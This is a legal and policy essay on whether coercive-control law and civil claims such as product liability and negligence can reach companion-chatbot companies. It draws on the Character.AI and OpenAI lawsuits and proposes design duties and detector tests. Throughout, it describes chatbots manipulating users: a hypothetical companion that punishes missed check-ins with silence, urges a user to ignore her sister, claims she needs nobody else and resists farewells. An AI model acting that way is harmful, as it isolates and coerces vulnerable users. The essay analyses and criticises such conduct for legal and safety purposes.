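In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), Justice Gordon of the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, adopted Bant's explanation of systems. The case concerned a college that had removed two safeguards from its enrolment process. Staff used to phone new students to check that they understood the cost, and withdrew those they could not reach before a debt fell due. After September 2015, the recruiter was present for the call, and the college stopped withdrawing students it could not reach. Recruiters earned a 20 per cent commission on students who stayed enrolled past the date the debt fell due. Justice Gordon inferred from the system's design that the college had intended to increase its profit by removing protections against exploitation.

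Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* predicts that the ruling will affect wrongdoing through AI. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, extends the theory to parent companies, which could matter if one company in a group trains a model and another sells the companion. But the college case concerned a civil law against unconscionable business conduct, which can apply without an identified victim, while section 76 always requires one. In English criminal law, section 250 still requires a senior manager to have committed the offence.

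### Wanting engagement and wanting control

A chatbot company would probably say that it wanted people to use its product and had no interest in whether they saw their family. The college similarly argued that it had wanted more revenue and had not intended its recruiters to mislead anyone. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot agreed that the line between wanting revenue and intending to mislead "is real". They still ruled against the college because it had taken advantage of people who had been enrolled through misconduct or were unsuitable for the course.

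For a chatbot, intent depends largely on why the user keeps coming back. If Maya opens the app every evening because she enjoys Leo's company, her sister's loneliness is a side effect. But if she opens it at one o'clock because she dreads another silence, the control is what produces the engagement. A person who intends a result also intends the means they choose to reach it, so a company that knowingly used dread to bring users back would struggle to deny that it meant to control them.

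Engagement figures alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, because both would appear as a daily visit. Wanting engagement also does not imply wanting to dominate, since hints kept people talking longer than guilt did in the Harvard experiments on farewells. Better evidence would be a comparison in which the company found that a friendly reminder worked as well as silence and chose silence anyway, or a message in which Dana explained that the feature worked because users were afraid to miss a check-in.

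### Evidence of what the company knew

Justice Gordon listed evidence that can reveal a company's system, including employees' testimony, pay and promotion criteria, complaint procedures, audit results and the default settings of automated programs. Evidence from outside the company can include patterns of harm among customers. A chatbot company would have equivalents of most of these.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could leave open |
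|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Staff knew of the behaviour, and perhaps of one user's distress | Whether anyone with authority saw them |
| Engagement experiments | The company compared designs and chose one | Whether it measured distress as well as return visits |
| Internal research | The company knew the risk to users in general | What it knew about the victim |
| Staff warnings | When managers learned of the problem | Whether the warning described this behaviour |
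| Staff targets and bonuses | What the company rewarded | Whether anyone wanted control |
| Published studies | Outsiders had identified the risk | Whether the company read them, and whether they apply to its product |

Engagement experiments could reveal the most about what the company knew. Suppose it gives half its users a version of Leo that goes silent and the other half a version that doesn't. If it records more return visits and more distress in the first group, then gives everyone the version that goes silent, it has knowingly accepted the harm. If it recorded only the visits, the prosecution would have to argue that the distress was obvious or that the company had deliberately avoided measuring it.

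Published studies are weaker evidence of what a particular company knew, but as they accumulate, a claim of ignorance becomes less plausible. The Harvard study of farewells named the apps it tested, and in March 2026 McGlynn and colleagues warned that many forms of chatbot abuse arise from "design and governance decisions rather than isolated misuse". A provider could dispute these findings, but it could no longer say that nobody had raised these concerns. Even so, it would not learn from a study of farewells that its check-ins were making Maya ill.

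Managers do not need to have thought of the behaviour as abuse. In the college case, an executive, Mr Wills, argued that he could not be liable for his part unless he knew that the college's conduct was unconscionable. The High Court held that he had to know the essential facts, but not how the law would describe them or the full consequences of the changes. He had discussed an investigation of another campus, where about 85 per cent of students had incurred debts without opening the online course. On the same reasoning, if Dana knew that Leo punished users with silence and that they rearranged their days to avoid it, she could not defend herself by saying that she had never heard of coercive control.

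The standard still required actual knowledge. The court quoted an older criminal case in which wilful blindness was enough to make someone an accessory, but negligence and recklessness were not. An executive who should have read the test results but did not would be harder to convict than one who read them and said nothing.

### Acting in the user's best interests

Companion apps often advertise benefits such as relief from loneliness, so a provider might try to rely on section 76's best-interests defence. That defence requires both a sincere belief that one was acting in the other person's best interests and reasonable behaviour.

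The belief must concern "the behaviour in question" and the interests of this victim, so a general wellness claim would not be enough. A company may sincerely believe that companion chatbots help lonely people without believing that ignoring Maya for a day will do her good. A profit motive would not rule out the defence, since paid carers can act in their patients' interests. But if Dana's emails were only about return visits, a jury would be unlikely to believe that she was thinking of Maya's welfare.

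The provider might raise the defence with an internal study in which users who had daily check-ins reported better moods. The prosecution would then have to disprove the defence, which favours the provider, but it would only need to disprove either the belief or the reasonableness of the behaviour. It could accept that Dana was sincere and still defeat the defence by showing that the behaviour was unreasonable.

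Whether a companion's check-ins are reasonable would depend on the details. Suppose a user with suicidal thoughts asks a companion to message him every evening, and it encourages him to ring his sister if he feels worse. He can turn the messages off, and the company designed them with clinicians. These messages regulate part of his day, but they are probably reasonable. Leo's check-ins began with similar concern for Maya's safety. He then punished her for missing one and told her not to answer her sister's calls, which would have made her less safe if anything had been wrong.

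Wellness claims could also damage a provider's case. Research a company commissions to support its advertising becomes part of the information it possesses. If the research found that most users felt better but anxious users became afraid of missing messages, a reasonable person with that information would be more likely to foresee what happened to someone like Maya. A company that described its product as good for anxious people would then have to explain why it left the silences switched on for them.

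## Which laws have been used against chatbot companies instead?

By early December 2026, no court appears to have applied coercive control law to a chatbot in a reported prosecution, protective order or judgment. Courts do not publish most protective orders, so a case could have gone unnoticed. The law is still expanding in cases between people. Massachusetts has allowed victims of coercive control to seek protective orders since 2024 (Bezner, *Appeals Court Answers Key Questions About Recent Expansion of Abuse Prevention Orders*, 2026). Canada's Supreme Court has recognised a civil claim for intimate partner violence, according to CBA National Magazine's *The challenge of proving coercive control* (2026).

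Families and state governments have sued chatbot companies under general civil law. Most of these claims don't require proof of an intimate relationship or an intention to control anyone. But people who sue for their own losses must usually prove that the product caused a kind of harm the law recognises. In the United States, they must also answer the argument that a chatbot's words are protected speech.

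### The case over Sewell Setzer's death

The most important ruling so far came in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, filed in a federal court in Florida against Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google. Tech Justice Law, which represents Sewell's parents, lists claims including wrongful death, product liability, negligence, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

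Many of Garcia's allegations resemble those made in coercive control cases. Sewell began using the app in April 2023, at 14. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his room, and he left his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character he had fallen in love with. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the character.

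In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide whether they would support each claim. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) allowed every claim except intentional infliction of emotional distress to continue. It did not decide whether a chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

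Garcia based one surviving claim on a Florida criminal law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. The claim used the rule of negligence per se, under which breaking a law designed to protect people can itself count as carelessness. A user in a place where coercive control is a crime might try the same method, but she would have to show that the company had broken that law, which would raise all the earlier problems about whether the relationship and the offender qualify.

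### How an app can be a product

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is responsible for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. This appeals to people suing chatbot companies because they don't have to prove that anyone at the company knew what the chatbot was doing. In a lawsuit over Character.AI, the defendants argued that it was a service rather than a product.

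American courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and they disagree about apps. Conway drew on an earlier Florida case in which a driver allegedly distracted by the ride-hailing app Lyft hit someone. The trial court in that case held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app rather than from any idea it expressed.

She divided Garcia's complaint in the same way. The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content. The alleged design defects were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters with human mannerisms, such as stuttering and an ellipsis that made a character appear to be typing. The court held that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects, and that the app was a product for the purposes of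 claims arising from those defects.

Other courts may disagree. Sanchez (2026), in *Are Apps Products?*, finds that trial courts reach inconsistent answers because they have no guiding authority. She describes how the court handling a large group of social media addiction cases tried to simplify the question by examining each function of an app separately. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critique of the ruling on Eric Goldman's blog, a law professor argues that product liability covers only physical goods, never online services.

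Examining each function would suit the invented log of Maya and Leo, the companion chatbot that punished her for missing check-ins. Leo's silence after a missed check-in is a function the company could switch off. But Maya would find it much harder to describe the sentence "You don't need anyone but me" as a defective part.

### A duty of care without control over the user

For her negligence claim, Garcia had to show that the companies owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law does not usually impose a duty to prevent someone's suicide, but a hospital that takes custody and control of a patient can acquire one. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody or control of her son. She argued that their control over the app was enough, but the court found no legal authority for that argument.

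The court instead found a duty under the rule that a person who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control that risk, must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the companies knew the dangers when they released the app. Her negligence claim could therefore proceed without a finding that the chatbot had dominated Sewell.

The court also allowed claims against Google, where Character.AI's founders had worked on an earlier language model. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI, supplied it with tailored computing services, and known from its own employees' research that such models could mislead users. If so, Google could be liable as a component manufacturer and for aiding Character.AI's wrongdoing, though the aiding claim requires actual knowledge.

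In the component ruling, the court relied on allegations that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. The app's use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough. Goldman's blog describes the ruling as a threat to every developer that lets another company build on its model, but the ruling was narrower than that.

### Why the emotional distress claim failed

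Intentional infliction of emotional distress looks most like coercive control, because it concerns deliberate or reckless cruelty and its effect on the victim. The court dismissed Garcia's claim for it and did not let her amend the claim.

Florida courts require "extreme and outrageous" conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact. In earlier cases, courts held that obscene comments, invitations to have sex and sexual gestures were not enough. Everything that happened to Sewell took place through a screen, without physical contact. Coercive control law was meant to correct this use of physical contact as the usual test of serious abuse.

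The court added that the conduct was directed at Sewell, not at his mother, Garcia, who was not present. Goldman's blog questions this, because Garcia was also suing on behalf of her son's estate. A living user suing for their own distress would avoid this second problem but not the first.

Courts in another state might be more willing to treat words alone as outrageous. But the claim also requires intent or recklessness, so it would be of little help if training had made the chatbot cruel without anyone at the company knowing.

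### What the claims replace

| Claim | What it replaces in the coercive control test | What it still requires | Result in *Garcia* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A defect replaces the relationship and the mental element | A product, and an injury caused by its defect or by a missing warning | Continued, but only for the app's design |
| Negligence | A duty of care replaces the relationship; carelessness replaces intent or knowledge | A foreseeable risk, lack of care, causation and a recognised injury | Continued |
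| Consumer protection | A deceptive or unfair business practice replaces controlling behaviour | Causation and actual damage, in a private claim in Florida | Continued |
| Intentional infliction of distress | Outrageous conduct replaces the pattern of control | Intent or recklessness, and severe distress caused by the conduct | Dismissed |

Consumer protection law depends heavily on what the user believed. Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed them. The court accepted that this deception could have harmed him, but noted that Garcia had not alleged he believed the characters presented as therapists were licensed. An adult like Maya, who always knew Leo was software, would need to identify another false statement or show that the practice was unfair even if it was not deceptive.

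State attorneys general can usually seek penalties and changes to a product without proving that it injured a particular person, so they can challenge a feature that has only a small effect on each of millions of users. But a penalty for misleading the public does not establish that the company controlled anyone.

### Causation and recognised harm

In a design case, a claimant must show that the defect itself caused the injury, not only that the chatbot did. If the defect was a missing age check, Garcia would have had to prove that a proper check would have kept Sewell off the app or changed what the chatbot said to him. The companies could have pointed to other possible causes, including his mental health, social media and his parents' decision to take away his phone five days before he died.

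In her failure-to-warn claim, Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the risks, and the court accepted this as sufficient at that stage. But under Florida law, such a claim fails if the person ignored the warning or already knew the danger. A provider could therefore protect itself by telling users every day that companions can be addictive, even if the warnings did not make attached users leave.

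In *Raine v OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents are suing in California for product liability, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. In its formal response in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and attributed any harm at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT, which its terms did not allow him to use without a parent's consent. The parents can answer that such use by a teenager was foreseeable. Neither argument depends on whether ChatGPT isolated Adam, although his parents could use the messages about his brother to explain why he did not seek help at home.

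The complete conversations would be important evidence, but claimants may struggle to get them. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that Character Technologies had withheld her son's last chats from her as trade secrets. The company stored all of those chats, including the side its chatbot generated. Prosecutors in a section 76 case could at least use police powers to obtain such records.

Even with perfect logs, a plaintiff would have to prove a harm that the law recognises, which means death, physical injury or, with limits that vary by state, psychiatric illness. Stark's theory treats coercive control as a loss of liberty, and civil law has no general claim for that loss. False imprisonment comes closest, but it requires physical confinement. If Maya lost touch with her sister and became dependent on Leo without becoming ill, she might recover her subscription fees under consumer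 law and little else. The chatbot cases that reach court are therefore likely to involve death or serious illness, even if other cases are clearer examples of control.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* together with other families' cases, so a jury will not decide these questions in that case. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the settled suits accused the platform of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. The May 2025 order therefore remains a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which other courts may consider but do not have to follow.

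Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), no other state had sued by October, when a large group of attorneys general filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy case. They said their investigations had found possible violations, including misleading claims about safety, characters posing as licensed professionals, and children's exposure to sexual content and self-harm. They had tried to negotiate terms with the company but could not reach agreement before it went bankrupt. The notice recounts the allegation that a chatbot had made Sewell emotionally dependent, but it does not use coercive control as a legal category.

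Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash. Litigation may therefore have contributed to the company's collapse without a court ever finding it liable, though the filing puts the cost of developing the product first.

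If a chatbot company goes bankrupt, injured users have a harder time getting compensation. In the United States, bankruptcy automatically pauses most private suits against the company. State governments can generally continue enforcing their laws but cannot collect money through those cases. Buyers in a court-supervised sale usually take the company's assets free of earlier claims, so injured users must compete with other creditors for the proceeds.

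According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the intellectual property and certain legal claims held by Character.ai for $20 million. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

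The sale includes adult users' chat histories. Before the auction, 42 attorneys general tried to stop it, and Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the opening $10 million deal set no privacy limits on the buyer. Character.AI now says it will not transfer accounts belonging to under-18s. But the states believe it misclassified many children as adults because it lacked adequate age checks for years, so some children's conversations could still be included. The states also want all users to have a chance to delete their data first. Deletion would protect users' privacy, but anyone considering a lawsuit would need to save a copy of their chats as evidence beforehand.

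### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI faces a growing number of suits, and Florida and other states have also sued it. The private cases vary in how closely they resemble chatbot-driven abuse. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's death (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In July, a California man with bipolar disorder sued, alleging that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

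That man survived, so he can give evidence about how the conversations affected him, unlike the victims in cases about a death. But his illness began before the conversations, and OpenAI could argue that the illness would have harmed him anyway. Negligence law does not automatically excuse a defendant because the victim was already vulnerable, but the man must still prove that the chatbot made his condition worse.

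A case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is further from coercive control. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, which would make this chatbot-enabled violence against other people. OpenAI replied in September 2026 that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's argument that it could not have foreseen the harm is stronger here than in a case like Maya's, where the person at risk was the user.

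### Why English law fits chatbots poorly

An English user would find a product liability claim harder to make. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but defines a product as "goods or electricity". Software built into a car or a toy can make the whole item defective. An app used over the internet is probably not "goods", although the courts have not settled the point. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, began a review of product liability law in 2025.

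The European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers software and medically recognised damage to psychological health. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not change the law in England.

A negligence claim does not require the chatbot to be a product, but the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care. English courts extend duties cautiously, by analogy with earlier cases, and no established category covers providers of companion chatbots. The argument for a duty would be stronger against a company that markets an app as emotional support and knows that some users are suicidal than against the provider of a general assistant. A user's suicide would not necessarily break the chain of causation, because the House of Lords held in *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008) that an employer was liable for the suicide of a man who had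 become depressed after an accident at work.

In English law, a negligence claim can compensate for a recognised psychiatric illness but not for distress alone. Maya's misery might satisfy section 76, but she would get no damages for it in negligence unless a doctor diagnosed a condition such as an anxiety disorder. Harassment law would help her more because it allows damages for anxiety.

England also has a civil claim for intentionally causing harm by words. In *Rhodes v OPO* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must have intended to cause at least severe distress, and that recklessness was not enough. The claimant must also have suffered physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness. The intention requirement is stricter than the mental element in section 76, so a claimant would still face the difficulty of proving what a provider intended.

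### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from restricting free speech. Courts apply it to private lawsuits too, because an award of damages can deter speech as effectively as a fine. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims.

The company relied on its users' right to receive speech. Conway agreed that it could assert their rights, as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law that stopped young men from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Constitution protects. She wanted to know how they were alike, since the Supreme Court had protected games because they communicate ideas. She also cited Justice Barrett's suggestion, in a case about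 social media, that a decision left to an AI model might not be an expressive choice by any human.

Critics found this unconvincing. Goldman's blog says that strings of words are speech by definition, and that the only real question is who is speaking. It also notes that Justice Barrett was speculating in a separate opinion that does not bind other courts. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) likewise argues that the ruling got the question wrong. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls the court's analysis "cursory" and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately.

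The critics are probably right that a chatbot's output is speech. People read its replies for their meaning, and a government that banned chatbots from criticising it would clearly be restricting speech. But protected speech can still lead to liability in some circumstances, so the defendants would not win just by showing that the output was speech.

### Liability for a pattern of words

American law already punishes some speech, such as threats and fraud, because of its effect on the listener. Courts also allow liability for speech that is an integral part of a crime. A person can be subject to a coercive control order even if he only sent text messages.

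Two cases about people who encouraged suicide show where courts may draw the line between protected speech and crime. In *Commonwealth v Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. She had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself in many text messages and finally by phone. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect words integral to the crime. *State v Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) concerned a man who posed online as a suicidal nurse. Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide because it covered too much speech, but upheld the ban on assisting suicide.

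The cases suggest that liability for a pattern of words can survive a constitutional challenge if the law is narrow and the words overpower a particular person's will. The court in Carter's case considered her relationship with the victim and the pressure she put on him, much as a court would in a coercive control case. But Carter was a human being, and prosecutors could show that she acted wantonly or recklessly. A company that released a chatbot has a weaker connection to each sentence the chatbot produces. Its lawyers could also argue that strict liability for words is unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in *Counterman v Colorado* (2023) that even in a prosecution for threats, the state must prove the speaker was at least reckless about how others would take them.

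Precedent on media companies favours the defendants. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes a "mountain" of rulings supporting the company's claim that courts dismiss negligence and product liability cases over harmful speech, including cases about suicide. Most of these earlier cases involved works such as songs and games, which were the same for everyone. Leo, however, used what Maya had told him about her sister and answered her when she resisted, which makes his messages more like Carter's texts and less like a record album.

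Chilled speech is a more serious concern. FIRE warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that civil suits could drive out disfavoured ideas. If a court made providers liable whenever a chatbot encouraged someone to cut off a partner or relative, the easiest precaution would be to stop chatbots from giving such advice at all. A woman whose husband was controlling her might then be told to talk things over with him. To protect honest advice to leave an abuser, a rule about isolation would need to require a sustained pattern that also strengthened the chatbot's own hold on the user.

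### Does focusing on design avoid the problem?

Conway limited the product claims to the app's design, which might make it unnecessary to decide whether the chatbot's output is speech. Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* treats chatbot output as expression but says this limit avoided the First Amendment defence.

Goldman's blog calls the line between design and expression "illusory". It argues that design is part of a developer's expression, and that nobody can explain why a feature is harmful without discussing what the app says. It cites *Angelilli v Activision*, an Illinois case about the game Roblox. Calling a game "addictive" seemed to the court like another way of calling it engaging, and the court thought expression should get the most protection when it has a strong effect.

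The blog's third argument is that companies cannot be liable for failing to check ages because the government may not require such checks. This argument has weakened since the blog made it, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their users' ages. The decision concerned sexual material and does not settle whether a state can require age checks for every chatbot, but the claim that age checks are always unconstitutional is now hard to defend.

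A court could separate design from content by asking whether the company could fix the defect without changing what its characters are allowed to say. By that test, age checks, a reporting button and limits on notifications are design. So is Leo's punishment for a missed check-in, because the company could switch it off without restricting what Leo can say when Maya returns. A human mannerism such as a stutter is harder to classify because it is part of how a character speaks. A rule against Leo telling Maya that her sister wants to come between them restricts content, even if the complaint calls it design.

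Training on users' ratings is the hardest case to classify as design or expression. The company chooses a training method rather than a particular message, which resembles Justice Barrett's example of an algorithm that gives people whatever they will like. But the effects of the training appear only in the chatbot's messages, and changing the method would change those messages. If a court treated the training as design, Maya could sue over nearly everything Leo wrote. If it treated the training as expression, she could sue over his silences but not over his advice to stop answering her sister.

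## What design duties do the criteria suggest?

A law could require Leo's provider to disable his silences, whether or not he and Maya were in a relationship and whatever anyone at the company intended. This would be a design duty, a requirement about how a provider builds, tests or monitors its product. The criteria for coercive control can help lawmakers choose such duties because they distinguish domination from intense but harmless attachment.

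Six design duties follow from the conduct in the earlier log. A few current laws impose similar duties, mostly to protect children. For an adult like Maya, British and American laws require little more than a reminder that she is talking to software.

### Six duties and how to test them

The tests below use simulated users, as the Harvard study of farewells did, but they run over weeks of conversation instead of a few exchanges.

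| Duty | Criterion behind it | Test | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discouraging of outside ties | Isolation | Users mention friends and relatives. The chatbot must not urge less contact unless the user describes harm or danger | Scripts, replies and scores for each version |
| No resistance to leaving | Restricted freedom | Users say goodbye, cancel or delete the account. The chatbot must accept without guilt, hints or delay | Every experiment on the length of conversations |
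| No claims of need or sole understanding | Dependence | Lonely users ask whether the chatbot needs them. It must not say that it would suffer without them or that nobody else understands them | Persona instructions, replies and complaints |
| No demands for check-ins | Regulation of daily life, punishment | A user agrees to daily messages, then misses three. The chatbot must not demand an explanation or turn cold | Notification rules and users' requests for reminders |
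| Limits on acting in a user's accounts | Control of contacts and money | A relative's invitation arrives in a dummy inbox. The agent must not hide, decline or delete it without a specific instruction | A log of actions that the user can read and reverse |
| Safe withdrawal of a companion | Dependence, distress | Staff rehearse a closure. Users get notice and can save their chats, and the companion does not plead to be kept | Notices, complaints and requests for support |

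A chatbot could pass the first test by never criticising anybody. The test should therefore include pairs of conversations that differ in one fact. For example, the user's sister teases her in one conversation and takes the user's wages in the other. The chatbot should give different advice in each, and the provider should count both needless criticism and unhelpful caution as failures.

A ban on guilt at farewells could push providers towards hints, which kept people talking longest in the Harvard experiments. A provider could also start a story shortly before a user's usual bedtime and leave it unfinished, so that the pressure came before any goodbye. The evidence should therefore cover all experiments on conversation length. The duty also needs an exception for a user who says goodbye after talking about suicide, because simply accepting the farewell could be dangerous.

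To enforce the third duty, people or models scoring the replies would have to judge their meaning, because a list of forbidden phrases would not work. A provider could delete "I exist solely for you" and keep "you always have me", which may have much the same effect on someone lonely. The scorers would also need to test both the provider's own personas and popular ones written by users.

A chatbot can also use claims of need to sell things. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, argues for a ban on undisclosed advertising in companion chats, because users think they are in a relationship and do not expect a sales pitch. A character who asks for a present that costs real money raises a similar problem, even if the price is clear.

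Punishment for a missed check-in may be hard to see in the text. For example, a companion might reply in three words instead of its usual three paragraphs. The test should compare its replies with those it gives an otherwise identical user who missed no check-ins. The rest of the app matters too, because a streak counter that resets after one absence can punish the user even if the chatbot writes nothing.

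Limits on account access could fail because users who approve many requests may stop reading them, so an agent should need separate permission to turn down a relative or cancel a journey. A controlling husband who knew the password could also use the log to track his wife's day.

The sixth duty deals with dependence that the product has already created. Figueroa recalls that a group of women in China suffered psychological distress in 2023 when a "boyfriend app" closed abruptly. A notice period would help, but a company could exploit it by offering to save the companion for a higher subscription. A bankrupt company might also be unable to afford to keep the service running. Dangerous behaviour should not continue during the notice period. If Leo punishes people, the provider should stop the punishments at once but keep Leo available.

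Passing a test does not prove that a behaviour never occurs, so providers would need to keep checking after release. If 1,000 simulated farewells produce no bad reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an app that receives a million farewells a day would send about 3,000 bad replies.

### Why a message filter misses the pattern

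A filter that reads single messages cannot connect Leo's request for check-ins on 29 March with his silence 36 days later, and the silence gives it no message to assess.

McGlynn and colleagues recommend systems that track escalation and cumulative context across a conversation. For companion chatbots, a single conversation may be too short to show a pattern, because users often start a new one each day. A detector would have to follow each user across conversations and look for a sequence in which the chatbot sets an expectation, the user fails to meet it, the chatbot penalises them and the user changes their behaviour.

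This kind of checking seriously intrudes on privacy. Maya's history contains her fears, her working hours and facts about her sister, who never agreed to any of it. A hacker, an abusive partner or the buyer of a bankrupt company could misuse these records. In a report, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, doubt that consent is an adequate legal basis for using such intimate data, especially when the user is vulnerable.

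A provider could reduce the risk by storing events instead of the conversation text. It might record only that a user missed a check-in on 4 May, that the companion was silent for a day and that the user apologised eleven times. It could keep this record on the user's phone and delete it after 90 days. But even this record would reveal that Maya was vulnerable, and without the surrounding text nobody could tell whether she and Leo had been writing a story. If the record never left her phone, the provider could not learn from it and a regulator could not inspect it.

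### How often a detector would be wrong

Errors matter more when the harm is rare. Suppose an app has 1,000,000 users, and 1 in 1,000 of them is in a harmful pattern. A detector finds 90 per cent of those cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a harmful pattern | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not in one | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
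| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

A flagged user is about 80 times as likely to be in a harmful pattern as the average user. But only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8 per cent, are right.

At that accuracy, the provider can justify only responses that do little harm to people flagged by mistake. It could turn off penalties and unrequested check-ins for everyone flagged, or show them how to change the companion's notifications. It could not justify deleting the companion, telling the user's family or calling the police, because almost 10,000 people would suffer this after being wrongly flagged. Even the message "your companion may be controlling you" could alarm or insult most of its recipients.

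Human reviewers could examine the flagged histories before anything more serious happened. At 20 minutes each, this would take 3,630 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year. Strangers would also read the intimate conversations of 9,990 people who had no problem.

A second automatic check might help. If it kept 90 per cent of the real cases and only 1 per cent of the false ones, 810 real cases and about 100 false ones would remain, and 89 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. But the two checks would probably make some of the same mistakes, because an intense but harmless romance could trigger both. If the second check kept 20 per cent of the false cases, only 29 per cent of the remaining flags would be right.

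The provider could also check only people at higher risk, such as heavy users. If 1 in 50 heavy users were in a harmful pattern, about 65 per cent of the original detector's flags would be correct. Most people's histories would stay unread, but this approach would miss anyone who obeyed the app after using it only briefly.

The same detector is much more useful for evaluating features than for identifying harmed users. Suppose the provider gives half its users a new version of Leo, which doubles the rate of harm among them to 2 in 1,000. The detector would flag about 5,445 people using the old version and 5,890 using the new one. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 200, so the provider would have good reason to withdraw the new version, although it still could not say which users had been harmed. This comparison works only if the new version does not make the detector more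 likely to flag harmless chats.

### Which laws regulate the relationship

Most chatbot laws address what users know, how old they are or whether they might harm themselves. Fewer address how a chatbot treats someone over time.

| Law | Status | Rules about the relationship | Other main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | None | Disclosure, response to suicide risk |
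| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | None | Disclosure, response to suicide risk, less sexual material for children |
| Washington HB 2225 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Limits guilt at leaving, isolation and similar techniques, for children only | Disclosure, response to suicide risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In application since February 2025 | Bans manipulation and exploitation of vulnerability if significant harm is likely | None in this article; another requires disclosure |
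| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | The draft opposed designs that aim at dependence, and obstacles to leaving | Disclosure, protection of children, human help in a suicide crisis |
| UK Online Safety Act | Covers some chatbots; consultation on the rest | None | Illegal content, children's access to harmful content |

The New York law requires a companion chatbot to say that it is not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California requires similar reminders for children, and for adults when a reasonable person might be misled. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello compare these laws with Australian and company rules in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026). They consider disclosure easy and worthwhile but, like Huntington, do not think it is enough to deal with attachment.

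The two laws also cover different products. New York excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for research, technical help or greater efficiency, so it is unclear whether its law covers ChatGPT. California excludes only systems used solely for such purposes, so its law probably does cover ChatGPT. Since some of the most serious allegations concern ChatGPT, California's wording is the better model.

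Washington's law comes much closer to the six duties. When a user is a child, it requires reasonable measures against techniques that prolong an emotional relationship. These include displays of loneliness or guilt when the child wants to leave, and messages that promote isolation from family or friends. The rules could help Maya if she were 17, but they would stop applying to her when she turned 18, even if Leo's behaviour stayed the same.

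Article 5 of the EU AI Act protects adults too. It prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that are meant to seriously distort someone's behaviour, or that have that effect, if they impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Like California's rule on coercive control, Article 5 can apply without proof of intent.

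SciencesPo's students and BEUC think Article 5 will rarely help users of companion chatbots, because its definition of manipulation is unclear and its threshold of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. They may be too pessimistic about psychological harm, since the Act's preamble mentions harm to psychological health. If Leo's punishments made Maya ill, the article might cover them. It would be harder to apply the article to the gradual loss of her sister.

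Controls on content are not enough, because a product that refuses every dangerous request can still make it very difficult for users to leave. In tests, Replika had strong guardrails but still encouraged dependency.

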